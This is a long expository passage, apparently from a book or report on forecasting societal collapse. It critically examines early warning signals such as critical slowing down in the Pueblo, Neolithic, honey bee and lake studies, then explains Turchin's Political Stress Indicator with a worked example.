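As *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance grows about fourfold and the half-life increases from 1 year to 6.6 years. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prints the variance formula without the squares, apparently by mistake, but in both versions the variance grows without limit as *a* approaches 1.

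The recovery rate r links a to the shrinking basin, because a = e^(−r). At the tipping point, r reaches zero and a reaches 1. In the earlier example, the recovery rate halved while the basin lost seven-eighths of its depth. If a had started at 0.5, it would have risen to 0.71, a small change for such a large loss of resilience. Even if nothing had changed, estimates of a from two separate 60-year stretches of data would differ by at least that much about one time in seven.

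The variance also depends on s², so worse droughts would increase it even if people recovered as fast as ever. A higher variance isn't always a bad sign. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* concludes that downturns made the populations that survived them more resilient.

Autocorrelation depends on whether bad years come in runs, though not on the size of the shocks. If a is the share of a shock's effect that remains a year later, and the noise has a lag-1 autocorrelation of b, then the lag-1 autocorrelation of the whole series is (a + b)/(1 + ab). With a fixed at 0.5, raising b from 0 to 0.4 raises the measured autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.75. Longer droughts can therefore make a society appear to recover more slowly even if its recovery rate hasn't changed. In their review, Dakos and colleagues suggest looking for the same signals in the outside driver,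 such as rainfall. If they appear there too, the driver may be producing the apparent warning.

Unlike the one-variable model, a society has many variables. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that when several variables interact, the signals may emerge only very close to the tipping point. Sudden pushes and fast-moving conditions, the other two routes to tipping described earlier, may produce no signals.

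### From a data series to a test

The usual procedure has five steps, and the choices made at each of them can distort the result.

**Choosing a series.** The series should record something people do routinely, at regular intervals, over a period much longer than a recovery takes. Widely spaced records can miss a slowing recovery. If the correlation between one year's value and the next (a) is 0.7, values ten years apart have a correlation of only 0.03, so a census every ten years would show almost nothing until recovery had become very slow. In their 2012 guide, Dakos and colleagues note that many sampling schemes are designed to avoid autocorrelation, which removes the information this method needs.

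Better measurement can look like slower recovery in the data. When newer satellite sensors replace older ones, measurement error falls and successive values become more alike, which raises autocorrelation. The same could happen when a statistics office improves its survey. But less error also lowers variance, which is one reason researchers check whether autocorrelation and variance rise together.

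**Removing the trend.** Steady growth makes neighbouring years alike, which produces autocorrelation even if every disturbance vanishes within a year. To remove this effect, researchers often subtract a smooth curve, calculated for each year by averaging the surrounding years and giving the nearest ones the most weight. A curve that is too flexible removes the slow deviations they want to measure, while one that is too stiff leaves some of the trend behind. An average centred on each year also uses later years, which a forecaster working in real time doesn't have. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* avoids this by using only past data at each point.

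The researcher moves a window along the series, calculating lag-1 autocorrelation and standard deviation for years 1 to 60, then years 2 to 61, and so on, and assigns each result to the last year of its window. Short windows give noisy estimates, while long ones average away the change. Neighbouring 60-year windows share 59 years of data, so the results tend to drift up or down for long stretches even when the underlying process is not changing.

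Kendall's tau measures how consistently a series of results rises or falls. It compares every pair of results and subtracts the share of pairs in which the later value is lower from the share in which it is higher. For the sequence 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so tau is 0.67. Tau runs from −1, when every later value is lower, to +1, when every later value is higher. It doesn't measure the size of a rise, so a steady climb from 0.30 to 0.31 scores 1. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* notes that tau may also miss a change that speeds up or slows down.

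Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall’s τ*, simulated a harvested population under constant conditions to see what values of tau arise by chance. Tau exceeded a certain value in one run in ten when the window covered 5% of the series, and in about four in ten when it covered half. In simulated populations whose conditions were getting worse, tau was usually positive with 2,000 observations, but with 200 or fewer its values were spread almost evenly around zero, much as they would be for random data. These populations were still far from their tipping point, so a series that ends closer to one might need fewer observations.

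**Comparing with randomised series.** Because chance can produce a high tau, the researcher generates perhaps 1,000 artificial series and counts how many score higher than the real one. A common method splits the real series into waves of different lengths, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them back together. The artificial series keep the overall autocorrelation of the original but have no built-in tendency for it to grow. If 20 of the 1,000 score higher than the real series, chance alone would produce a tau that high about 2% of the time. This assumes that the quality and quantity of the data stayed the same throughout, which is often untrue of historical records.

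### Eight centuries of Pueblo construction

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, applied this procedure to the farmers who lived around the Four Corners, where Colorado, Utah, Arizona and New Mexico now meet, between about AD 500 and 1300. Archaeologists have recovered structural timbers from many of their settlements. Where a timber's outermost ring survives, it gives the year the tree was cut down. The number of trees cut each year serves as a record of construction.

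Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, calls the tree-cutting record a "social thermometer" in Washington State University's *Social tensions preceded disruptions in ancient Pueblo societies*. The researchers assumed only that insecurity, unrest and doubts about the future would affect how much people built. Tree-cutting doesn't directly measure what people thought of their society.

They used a simple model to show how attitudes could produce slowing down. Each person either accepts the status quo (−1) or wants change (+1), and A is the average:

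A(next year) = tanh(P + c · A(this year) + noise)

P is how serious people think their problems are, c is the pressure to agree with others, and tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps A between −1 and +1. For small deviations from equilibrium, the model reduces to the AR(1) equation, with a = c(1 − A²). If c is 1.5, a is about 0.29 when 95% of people are content (A = −0.9) and about 0.77 when 85% are. The old order collapses when a reaches 1, at which point 79% are still content. In this model, a survey asking people whether they wanted change would therefore show a large majority against it right up to the tipping point.

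Autocorrelation rose unevenly, with a tau of 0.66, even in the researchers' simulation of this model, which is designed to tip. The standard deviation rose almost without interruption. An uneven trend in real data is therefore compatible with both the theory and chance.

The Pueblo record has four periods of heavy construction with slumps between them. Archaeologists had already distinguished these periods by their buildings and pottery, and named them Basketmaker III and Pueblo I, II and III. The first three ended around 700, 900 and 1140, and the last in the late 1200s. Communities broke up during the slumps, and people tried new places to live and new ways of building. The researchers counted five transformations: the ends of the four periods and a sharp fall in tree-cutting in 1217, in the middle of Pueblo III.

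For most periods, the researchers removed the trend with a 30-year smoothing curve and used a 60-year moving window. The two halves of Pueblo III were too short, so for those they used a 15-year curve and a 20-year window. They left out the slumps so that the fall in construction couldn't produce the signal.

Autocorrelation and variance both rose before four of the five transformations. Washington State University's account mentions only three because it leaves out the break in 1217. A comparison with 1,000 randomised series for each period put the probability of getting such a set of rises in autocorrelation by chance at 0.0038. The result held for a range of smoothing curves and window lengths, and after the researchers averaged the data over two years to remove an alternation between busy and quiet years.

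The figure of 0.0038 combines the results from the separate periods using Fisher's method, which multiplies their p-values and calculates how often chance alone would give a product at least that small. A low combined figure doesn't mean that the evidence was strong in every period. Four p-values of 0.06 would combine to about 0.004, and so would one of 0.001 and three of 0.23.

The growth of the record may explain part of the signal. The researchers looked at phases in which construction was increasing, so the number of timbers was rising too. Chance affects which timbers survive and get dated, and it matters most when there are few of them, so the measured autocorrelation can rise with the number of timbers even if the true a does not change. If the true a stayed at 0.5 and real construction varied by about 30% around its trend, the measured autocorrelation would be about 0.16 with an average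 of five timbers a year and about 0.41 with 50. The variance of the counts would also be higher with 50. The randomised series would not reveal this problem, because they have no comparable change in the amount of data. The simultaneous rise in both measures is therefore weaker evidence here than it would be for a series of constant quality.

Other evidence does point to growing trouble. Archaeologists have found signs of increasing violence towards the ends of Pueblo I, II and III. In southwestern Colorado, wealth inequality peaked late in Pueblo I, late in Pueblo II and early in Pueblo III, and violence peaked after each. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that as villages grew, yields per person fell, people had to walk to more distant fields, and inequality caused resentment.

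They also considered a simpler explanation for the autocorrelation, that people increasingly repeated what they had done the year before, but thought it unlikely because habit shouldn't increase the variance. In most periods, construction also followed farming conditions more closely as time went on, though only one of these correlations was statistically significant.

### Whether drought explains the Pueblo transformations

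Maize made up most of the Pueblo diet, so drought is an obvious rival explanation. The researchers used tree rings to estimate what fraction of the region was suitable for growing maize each year, then averaged each year's figure with those of the previous five. Earlier work had found a closer match between poor harvests and transformations, but its averages included later years, and a harvest can't affect decisions people made before it.

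Construction tended to rise and fall with these six-year averages, but poor conditions alone didn't account for the transformations. Basketmaker III and Pueblo I both ended in lean times, yet each had come through worse ones earlier. At the end of Pueblo II, construction began to fall before the drought of the mid-1100s. Kohler thinks drought and social tension together caused the transformations, and that even a modest drought could end an era when tension was high. This fits the distinction between trigger and pressure, although the drought at the end of Pueblo II seems to have come too late to be the first trigger.

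These comparisons cover how bad the harvests were, but not whether bad years came in longer runs towards the end of each period. Longer runs could raise the autocorrelation of construction without any change in how people recovered. This possibility is worth taking seriously because construction reflected several years of farming conditions at once.

### The transformation without a warning

In the fifth and most dramatic transformation, all the remaining farmers had left the Four Corners by the end of Pueblo III, mostly moving south and southeast. After the sharp drop in 1217, construction stayed unusually low for about a decade. Autocorrelation and variance then moved erratically and did not clearly rise before people left.

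Scheffer and colleagues offer two explanations: either the data were too few and too noisy, or this departure really was different. Conditions for maize improved for a while, then worsened sharply as construction collapsed from the 1270s. Foraging groups may have put pressure on the farmers, many immigrants had arrived around 1220, and a new way of life was attracting people to the northern Rio Grande. They conclude that the final departure must have had outside causes, including climate and pressure from other groups.

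This conclusion seems too strong. With a 20-year window, the standard error of an autocorrelation estimate is about 0.2, so a substantial loss of resilience could easily have gone unnoticed. The drought of 1217 might also have left society fragile from the start of the final phase, in which case there would have been no further rise in autocorrelation to detect. In either case, a forecaster using this method in 1270 would have had no warning of the largest change in the record.

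### Neolithic Europe

Sean Downey, Randall Haas and Stephen Shennan had already tried the method on European societies from 8,000 to 4,000 years ago. Phys.org's *Statistical study offers evidence of warning signs before Neolithic community collapse* (2016) includes the abstract of their paper. In many regions, the arrival of farming led to rapid population growth and then to instability and collapse. Autocorrelation and variance both increased before the collapse in seven of the nine regions they studied.

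Seven regions out of nine is only modest evidence by itself, because at least seven would show the pattern 9% of the time if each had an even chance of doing so. The case therefore depends on the statistical tests and on the quality of the population estimates. According to Phys.org, the researchers also worked forwards from signals to collapses and found the signals remarkably accurate. But all nine series led up to a collapse, so there was little opportunity for a false alarm.

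The warnings also came very early. IFLScience's *Warning signs detected for collapse of ancient populations* reports that the population of the Paris Basin fell suddenly about 6,225 years ago, and that the signs appeared about 6,800 and 6,300 years ago. The first sign came about 575 years before the collapse, which is more than twenty generations, and the second about 75 years before.

There are no population counts for Neolithic Europe, so the researchers used radiocarbon dates. More people should leave more charcoal, bone and other datable material. Each radiocarbon date is a range of possible years, often covering a century or more, with a probability for each year. Adding up these probabilities for all the samples from a region gives a curve that stands in for population.

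This curve can go wrong in several ways:

- Old material is more likely to have decayed, which makes earlier populations look smaller than they were.
- Archaeologists date the sites and periods that interest them or that they have money to study.
- Twice as many people may not leave twice as much charcoal.
- The calibration curve that converts radiocarbon measurements into calendar years has flat stretches and wiggles, which can create false peaks and dips.

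Dating uncertainty is an especially serious problem for measuring recovery. Each sample's possible dates are spread over many neighbouring years, so those years look alike even if the population was changing quickly. The curve therefore has high autocorrelation to begin with, and a change in dating precision can alter that autocorrelation. Downey and his colleagues ran simulations to test for sampling bias, atmospheric effects, calibration error and the loss of old material, and concluded that these were unlikely to explain the pattern. These simulations are the best defence available, but they cover only errors that the researchers knew how to model.

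Other evidence supports the broad outline of growth and decline. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* finds from settlement counts that most regions grew after the first farmers arrived and then declined within a few hundred years. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* compares radiocarbon curves with the proportion of young people in cemeteries, which is higher in growing populations. The two measures agree fairly well on the growth. The cemetery data also show a later dip, but it was not statistically significant.

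*Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* reports that forest grew back there between 2900 and 2500 BC, which suggests that people had abandoned fields and pastures. This decline came more than a thousand years after the one in Downey's study. All of this makes it more likely that the collapses happened, but it is much weaker evidence that the small fluctuations before them, which the warning signals depend on, are real.

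The Neolithic and Pueblo studies also come from a small group of researchers. Scheffer wrote *Anticipating societal collapse* (2016), the commentary that accompanied the Neolithic paper, and Downey and Shennan reviewed the Pueblo paper. This isn't improper, but a test by researchers with no stake in the method would add more evidence than another success from the same group.

### Series from modern societies

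Modern societies produce far better data. Monthly building permits are probably the closest equivalent of Pueblo tree-cutting. Tax receipts, electricity use, food prices, school attendance and bank deposits also record ordinary activity and could reveal slower recovery. According to Business Insider's *This is what it looks like when society collapses*, Downey has suggested using contemporary population databases and looking for slower recovery before the Maya and Roman collapses.

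More frequent data can't fully make up for a short record. If a society takes five years to get halfway back to normal, thirty years of daily figures still contain only a handful of recoveries. Governments also smooth many of these series on purpose. A controlled bread price may barely move for years while the subsidies that hold it down drain the treasury, so a forecaster would do better to track spending on the subsidies.

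Researchers have tried the method on some modern social data. Dakos and colleagues reviewed 229 studies that looked for early warnings in real data, about 12% of them in the social sciences, covering politics, social behaviour, transport and finance. Across all fields, 67.8% of the studies reported success and 3.4% reported failure, with no outright failures in the social sciences. The reviewers warn against taking these figures at face value, because journals prefer positive results and most studies looked back from a transition already known to have happened. Journals do publish some failures, including *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), a study of honey bee colonies.

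Some of the most favourable results come from studies of individual behaviour. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) looked at students' activity over time and found slowing down in 88.2% of the students, mostly towards the end of their records. It cautions that a student who leaves after a sudden event, such as a family crisis or a move to another town, may give no warning. Unlike a country's record, a student's record can contain many small lapses and recoveries within a short period, and researchers can study many more students than countries at once.

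Epidemic data have been less helpful. The method works best when conditions change much more slowly than the system recovers. Before the second wave of COVID-19, these timescales overlapped, which obscured the signals in case counts. The same problem could affect a country whose politics or economy changes within a few months.

In financial markets, variance often does not rise before a crash. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008 followed accelerating growth and often stable or falling volatility, while different assets increasingly moved together. This is hard to reconcile with its own description of larger fluctuations as a universal warning sign. A forecaster who relied on rising volatility could have missed some of the largest crashes on record.

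To use slowing down in the Peru forecast, we would need to know how often it appears before a crisis and how often it appears in countries that stay stable. The Pueblo study suggests that it appears before about 80% of crises, based on only five cases. The study gives no figure for stable countries, because every period it examined ended in a transformation. If slowing down also appeared in 20% of stable countries, it would be as informative as a flag from the 80% test described earlier. If it appeared in half of them, it would raise a 2% annual risk to only 3.2%.

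## False alarms and missed collapses

Slowing down gives a reliable warning only under certain conditions. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026), a review of warnings for climate tipping points, lists four: the system must drift slowly towards a tipping point, the random disturbances must be small and simple, the data must be good and frequent, and outside conditions must keep changing in the same direction. A society could easily fail to meet any one of these, and the review adds that it is often unclear how to check whether a particular system meets them.

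### Collapses without a warning

A big enough shock can overturn a society that has lost no resilience. In the equation for the shrinking basin, dx/dt = a − x², the largest survivable push is 2√a. A push of 3√a tips the system even if a has never changed, and recovery does not slow beforehand. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, give the example of North American vegetation, which changed rapidly around the end of the last ice age because the climate did. For a society, the equivalent might be a new disease or an invasion by a much stronger army.

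Resilience still affects how large a shock has to be to cause a collapse. Boettiger and colleagues cite a suggestion that climate change had put ecosystems under severe stress just before the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. If so, slowing down might have preceded the extinctions, but it would not have been a sign that an asteroid was coming.

Conditions can also change faster than a system can follow. Suppose the whole basin moves sideways, with the lip at its trailing edge. If it moves faster than the ball can follow, the ball falls behind and goes over the lip. This happens even though the basin is as wide and deep as before and, as *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) points out, has a stable resting point at every moment. A government might manage to retrain its workforce over thirty years but not over three.

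*Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) reports the view of the mathematician Peter Ashwin and his colleagues that there is no reason to expect warnings in such cases, because the system never loses stability. That is slightly too strong for this simple model. A ball following a moving basin sits closer to the lip, where it recovers at a rate of 2√(a − v) instead of 2√a. Recovery therefore slows gradually if the basin speeds up gradually, but after a sudden speed-up the slowdown comes too late to appear in the data.

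Abrupt change can also happen with no tipping point nearby. A chance run of ordinary shocks can push a system out of a stable state even when its resilience isn't declining. Boettiger and colleagues describe a study of 25 abrupt climate changes during the last ice age that found no slowing down and attributed them to chance, though other researchers dispute this. In some models of vegetation, a change in one place spreads to the next until the whole landscape has changed, even though each place is still far from its own tipping point. A revolt that spreads from province to province could transform a state in the same way.

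A record without a warning signal is weak evidence of safety, because other activity can hide the signal. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* examines records that mix a part of the system that is losing stability with parts that are not. If healthy activity accounts for nine-tenths of the variance in a building record, and an alarm goes off when the total variance has risen by half, the variance of the fragile part must rise sixfold to set off the alarm. In the shrinking-basin model, this happens when the parameter a has fallen to 1/36 of its starting value, 97% of the way to the tipping point. A record of the fragile part alone would have set off the alarm 56% of the way there.

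### Slowing down before a harmless change

Recovery can slow down before a change that is gradual, reversible or even welcome. A standard equation shows why the usual indicators can't tell the difference:

du/dt = μu + su³

Here u is the distance from equilibrium, and the equilibrium is stable while μ is negative. For small u, the u³ term is tiny, so the speed of recovery depends only on μ. As μ rises towards zero, recovery slows in the same way whatever the value of s. Once μ passes zero, the system moves smoothly to a new state close to the old one if s is negative, but moves far away from the old state if s is positive.

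Sanders, Kuehn and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning of critical transitions*, tried to estimate s from simulated data preceding the change. Their method worked best when records were long, the system was close to the threshold and random disturbances were strong. Under these conditions, a chance disturbance is also most likely to tip the system before anyone finishes the analysis.

It may also be unclear whether the coming change is for better or worse. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out*, the study of students' activity, found that about 78% of the students with early signals later had a major change in their grades. A student may slow down before giving up, or while struggling with harder material just before a breakthrough. By analogy, a country might show the same signal before a civil war or before an orderly change of constitution.

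### The error of studying only collapses

In 1968, the California Supreme Court reversed a conviction that had rested on a probability calculation. An expert witness had put the chance that a random person would match the culprit's description at less than 1 in 12 million. Treating this figure as the probability that the defendant was innocent is a mistake, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, because more than one person in a population of millions might match.

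Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, argue that researchers make a similar mistake when they test warning signals only on systems they already know collapsed. They simulated 1,000 populations that die out if they fall below a critical size. Conditions stayed constant, but 266 of the populations died out by chance. Before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation often rose much more than in the populations that survived, even though no population had lost resilience.

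This happens because a stable population tends to return to its normal size, so it can reach the critical size only through a quick run of bad luck. During that run, low values follow one another, which raises the autocorrelation. The values are also far from normal, which raises the variance.

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. The resilience of 1,000 societies never changes, but 20 of them collapse through bad luck. A researcher counts a rise in autocorrelation as a warning if only 10% of ordinary records contain a rise that large. Of the 20 collapsed societies, 8 show such a rise because their records end in a run of bad years. If their records were like ordinary ones, about 2 would show it, and 8 or more would do so only about once in 2,400 tries. The researcher wrongly concludes that the societies were losing resilience.

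Checking the 980 survivors would have revealed the problem, because 98 of them have the same warning. Even then, 8 of the 106 societies with a warning collapsed, or 7.5% compared with a base rate of 2%, but this difference comes entirely from the final run of bad years. If every record stopped before that run began, about 2 of the 20 collapsed societies would have a warning, the same 10% rate as among survivors. About 2 of the 100 societies with a warning would then have collapsed, which matches the base rate.

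The Pueblo and Neolithic studies are both open to this error, because neither included cases that stayed stable. Scheffer and colleagues left out the slumps in construction, which helps, but a run of bad luck can begin before the slump is visible. Their randomised series don't solve the problem either, because they can't replace records of societies that survived.

### Honey bees and lakes

A fairer test includes survivors. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* studied ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. Five were heavily infested with *Varroa* mites and collapsed, while beekeepers treated the other five, which survived. Bees keep a healthy hive at about 35 °C in summer, so the researchers used temperature as a stand-in for colony strength. For each date, they calculated the indicators using only the data available by then, as a forecaster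 would have to.

They scored each indicator by its area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it gave a stronger warning for a randomly chosen case that collapsed than for a randomly chosen case that survived. A perfect indicator scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
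| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The best indicator was whether the hive was getting colder, though healthy hives also cool in autumn. The researchers then chose the alarm level that best separated the survivors from the collapses among these same hives. With daily data, the alarm went off in all five surviving hives and in only three of the five that collapsed. With more frequent readings, it went off in all ten.

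With only ten hives, five in each group, a useless indicator would typically score almost 0.2 above or below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the test can't rule out a modest ability to predict. The accompanying simulations are stronger evidence that the method is impractical here. With a year of data, no lasting signal reached statistical significance, however often the researchers took readings. Even under ideal conditions, reaching significance took about 1,600 days, whereas mites can destroy a colony in one or two years. Temperature was also a poor stand-in for the colony's condition, since it sometimes held steady while the colony shrank.

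Lakes should suit the method better, because much of the theory of tipping points comes from them. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, used long plankton records from nine lakes. They first looked for true tipping points, where a small change in conditions produces a large shift that doesn't simply reverse when conditions do. They treated the plant and animal plankton in each lake as separate communities, and found tipping points in only four of the 18. Several others had changed abruptly, but the theory gives no reason to expect a warning before changes of that kind.

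They then tested the indicators on 44 series that led up to a tipping point and 242 that did not. Most did no better than guessing. The best method, which combined several series, had an estimated 59% chance of classifying a case correctly with monthly data and 71% with yearly data. Both uncertainty ranges, 38–77% and 47–87%, include 50%. These are best-case results, because the researchers had chosen the ways of removing trends and seasons that worked best on the lakes that tipped.

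A high hit rate can be worthless if a model also raises many false alarms. With monthly data, the machine-learning model EWSNet flagged 92% of the series that were about to tip, but also 80% of those that weren't. If a test with those rates flagged a country with a 2% annual risk of crisis, the estimated risk would rise to only 2.3%. When the researchers rescaled the data, EWSNet flagged 12% of the series that were about to tip and 23% of those that weren't, which is worse than guessing.

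### Mesa Verde and Zuni

Archaeologists have made one comparison between a society that broke up and a neighbour that reorganised. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) compares two Pueblo farming regions that went through the same long droughts. In the late 1200s, Mesa Verde emptied as people left the Four Corners. It lost probably well over 25,000 people, after a rise in violence and defensive building. People at Zuni stayed, but between about 1260 and 1300 they moved from scattered houses of 2 to 20 rooms into planned towns of 200 to 1,500 rooms. There is no direct evidence of violence before that move.

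The researchers used surveys of more than 2,500 dwellings to measure how much settlements varied in size at 50-year intervals, which were too long for measuring autocorrelation. Variation rose sharply before both transformations and peaked higher at Mesa Verde. A forecaster in 1250 who relied on this rise would have been right to predict a transformation in both regions, but a prediction of collapse would have been right in only one.

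Spielmann and colleagues see the higher peak in settlement size variation at Mesa Verde as support for their hypothesis that more severe transformations have stronger signals, though they say more cases are needed to know whether the size of the peak matters. With only one more severe case and one less severe case, any difference between the regions could explain the higher peak. Public plazas also varied much more in size at Mesa Verde, and its people kept using restricted ritual buildings while those at Zuni largely gave them up. These differences may be better evidence of how each society handled the strain than the variation in settlement size.

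The rise in variation in the Zuni case needn't reflect slower recovery. Variation rose because a few settlements had already grown into the first large villages. The final change was a move into large towns, so the "warning" was partly the beginning of that change. The study also has no region that didn't change, so it can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

The Mesa Verde result also conflicts with the tree-cutting record, which had no clear signal before the same departure. The two records measure different things over different time steps, and a forecaster could not have known in advance which to trust.

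### Whether the indicators measure resilience

Defenders of the method reply that critics expect too much of it. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* recommends treating the indicators as probabilistic assessments of changing resilience rather than predictions of imminent collapse. A society might lose resilience, avoid any serious shock and recover, in which case the signal would have been correct even though no collapse followed. The review also suggests that combining several measures may be more reliable than using any one alone.

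The first part of this reply is reasonable, and experiments support it. Boettiger and colleagues describe experiments in which yeast and cyanobacteria recovered more slowly as researchers pushed them towards a known tipping point. In another experiment, researchers added predators to a lake and found warning signals before it shifted, using a neighbouring lake as a control. In all of these experiments, researchers understood the mechanism and could measure the system closely, but they usually can't do either for a country.

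But the reply doesn't explain the bee results. The indicators failed to distinguish mite-ridden hives from treated ones, a task that didn't require predicting when a hive would collapse. Temperature may have been the wrong thing to measure, but building permits or tax receipts could also be the wrong things to measure in a society.

The lake study provides only weak support for combining series. With the same type of calculation, single series had a 57% chance of a correct classification with monthly data and 67% with yearly data. Combining them added two percentage points for monthly data and four for yearly data. O'Brien and colleagues do favour measuring resilience, but with newer methods that don't assume a tipping point.

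The claim may also become impossible to test. If researchers treat a collapse after a signal as evidence of lost resilience, and treat the absence of a collapse as lost resilience that happened to do no harm, no result can count against the method. Its defenders need a separate measure of resilience, such as how long food prices or tax revenue take to recover from the next bad harvest. If the method works, countries with a signal should recover more slowly than similar countries without one.

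### Checks a forecaster can run

**The comparison should include cases that did not collapse.** The Task Force's matching method works here too, if the forecaster calculates the indicator in the same way for every country. The records should be of similar quality, because gaps and extreme values can distort the results (*Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators*). Records often deteriorate as a state does, and this alone could create a difference between the countries that collapsed and those that did not.

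If no comparable societies exist, calm periods in the same society's history can serve as controls. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, used the same kind of control with brain recordings of 105 seizures in 28 patients. They compared the hours before seizures with the rest of each recording, then repeated the comparison 19 times with the seizure times shuffled. The real times gave a stronger result than all the shuffled ones at only about a seventh of the recording sites. Most of those sites pointed to faster rather than slower recovery before a seizure.

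**Forecasters should set the threshold and the deadline in advance.** Du Plessis and colleagues argue that a warning needs a deadline as much as a forecast question does. For Peru, a usable rule might be to expect an onset of instability in 2027 or 2028 if the lag-1 autocorrelation of monthly building permits over the previous ten years is above 0.8 on 31 December 2026. The forecaster should use one set of countries to choose the 0.8 threshold and the method of removing the trend, then test the rule on another set. The right threshold also depends on what people will do with the warning. A low threshold and many false alarms may be acceptable if the response is to check grain stocks, which costs little, but evacuating a city calls for a much higher threshold.

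Forecasters should report their false-alarm rate. Du Plessis and colleagues recommend a score called informedness, which is the share of crises caught minus the share of stable cases wrongly flagged. The score is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. EWSNet caught 92% of crises but wrongly flagged 80% of stable cases, so it scores 0.12. The Task Force model scores 0.67 on its results for 1995–2004.

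The number of stable countries tested matters as much as the share falsely flagged. If a test flags none of 20 stable countries, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. If the base rate of crises is 2% and the test catches 80% of them, the chance of a crisis after a flag could then be as low as 10%. If the test instead flagged none of 100 stable countries, that chance would be at least 35%.

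## Measuring pressure from wages, elites and state debt

Slower recovery can show that a society is becoming fragile, but not why. Structural-demographic theory, Goldstone's account of revolutions, attributes fragility to three causes: workers' pay grows more slowly than the economy, too many people compete for elite positions, and the state runs short of money and public trust.

Goldstone developed the theory to explain the English Civil War of the 1640s. In his account, long population growth left England with more workers than its economy could employ, more would-be elites than positions for them, and increasingly fragile state finances. He combined these pressures in a single index, the Political Stress Indicator (PSI), which rose before the war. He found the method also worked for the French Revolution and nineteenth-century revolutions in France and Germany. Turchin (2013), in *Modeling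 Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, changed the formulas and applied them to the United States.

### How the pressures reinforce one another

The relative wage is a typical worker's pay divided by GDP per head. It falls when pay grows more slowly than GDP per head, which tends to happen when more people want work than employers need to hire. The money that doesn't go to workers goes to owners and employers, so more people become rich enough to join the elite. Turchin finds that in both the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, American relative wages began to fall about 20 years before elite numbers began to grow.

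The theory counts political and military leaders, as well as the rich, as elites. The number of people who want to be senators or generals can double in a generation, while the number of posts barely changes. Turchin calls this mismatch elite overproduction. Competition for posts gets fiercer, and some of the losers turn against the system and lead other discontented people. Hong Xiuquan did this in Qing China after failing the civil service examinations.

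*Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence in which the state weakens last. Wealthy families lock in low taxes and hereditary privileges, which deprives the state of revenue. A poorer state can do less to relieve hardship or put down revolts, so people trust it less, and it loses the authority it needs to carry out reforms. By then, a riot or a famine may trigger a crisis.

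### The Political Stress Indicator term by term

The index multiplies a component for the general population, one for the elites and one for the state:

PSI = (U × A / w) × (e / (s × ε)) × (Y/G × D)

| Symbol | What it measures | Source for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| w | Relative wage of production workers | MeasuringWorth, a database of historical wages and prices |
| U | Share of the population living in cities | *Historical Statistics of the United States* |
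| A | Share of the population aged 20 to 29 | Census Bureau |
| e | Elites as a share of the population | Calculated from w |
| ε | Average elite income divided by GDP per head | Calculated from w and e |
| s | Government employees per head of population | Assumed roughly constant |
| Y/G | National debt divided by GDP | Treasury |
| D | Share who trust the federal government only some of the time or never | Pew Research Center surveys, from 1958 |

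The urban share is in the formula because people who live close together can organise more easily. People in their twenties are easier to recruit into radical movements, and when an unusually large group of them enters the job market at once, they push down their own wages.

Nobody counts a country's elites every year, so Turchin simulates their numbers with an equation for the yearly change in their share of the population:

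de/dt = μ₀(w₀ − w)/w

Here w₀ is the relative wage at which as many people fall out of the elite as join it, and μ₀ sets how quickly the elite grows or shrinks in response to wages. In his model of America before the Civil War, w₀ is 1 and μ₀ is 0.002 a year. With those values, a relative wage of 0.8 adds 0.05 percentage points a year to the elite share, which therefore rises from 1.0% to 1.3% in six years.

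Raising the wage back to w₀ only stops the elite from growing. The wage has to rise above w₀ for the elite to shrink. This fits Turchin and Korotayev's claim that better living standards did not end past crises until elite numbers had also fallen.

Average elite income comes from a second equation:

ε = (1 − λw)/e

λ is the share of the population that works, usually about half. Workers receive a share λw of GDP, and the elites divide the rest. The equation leaves nothing for the state. Turchin considered this reasonable for nineteenth-century America, when government was tiny, and wrote that the twentieth century needed a more elaborate version. But the formula that he and Korotayev give for the modern United States still leaves out the state.

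### A worked example

Suppose over some years a country's relative wage falls from 1.0 to 0.8 and its elite share rises from 1.0% to 1.3%. Its debt grows from 60% to 100% of GDP, and the share of people who distrust the government rises from 50% to 80%. Half the population works throughout, and nothing else changes.

| Component | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population: 1/w | 1.00 | 1.25 | × 1.25 |
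| Elites: e/ε | 0.01/50 | 0.013/46.2 | × 1.41 |
| State: debt/GDP × distrust | 0.30 | 0.80 | × 2.67 |
| PSI | | | × 4.7 |

The index rises about 4.7-fold, mostly because of the state component. If debt and distrust had stayed the same, it would have risen by only 76%.

The elites' share of GDP rises from 50% to 60%, but there are 30% more of them, so their average income falls from 50 to about 46 times GDP per head. The model thus represents an elite that is richer as a group but more competitive.

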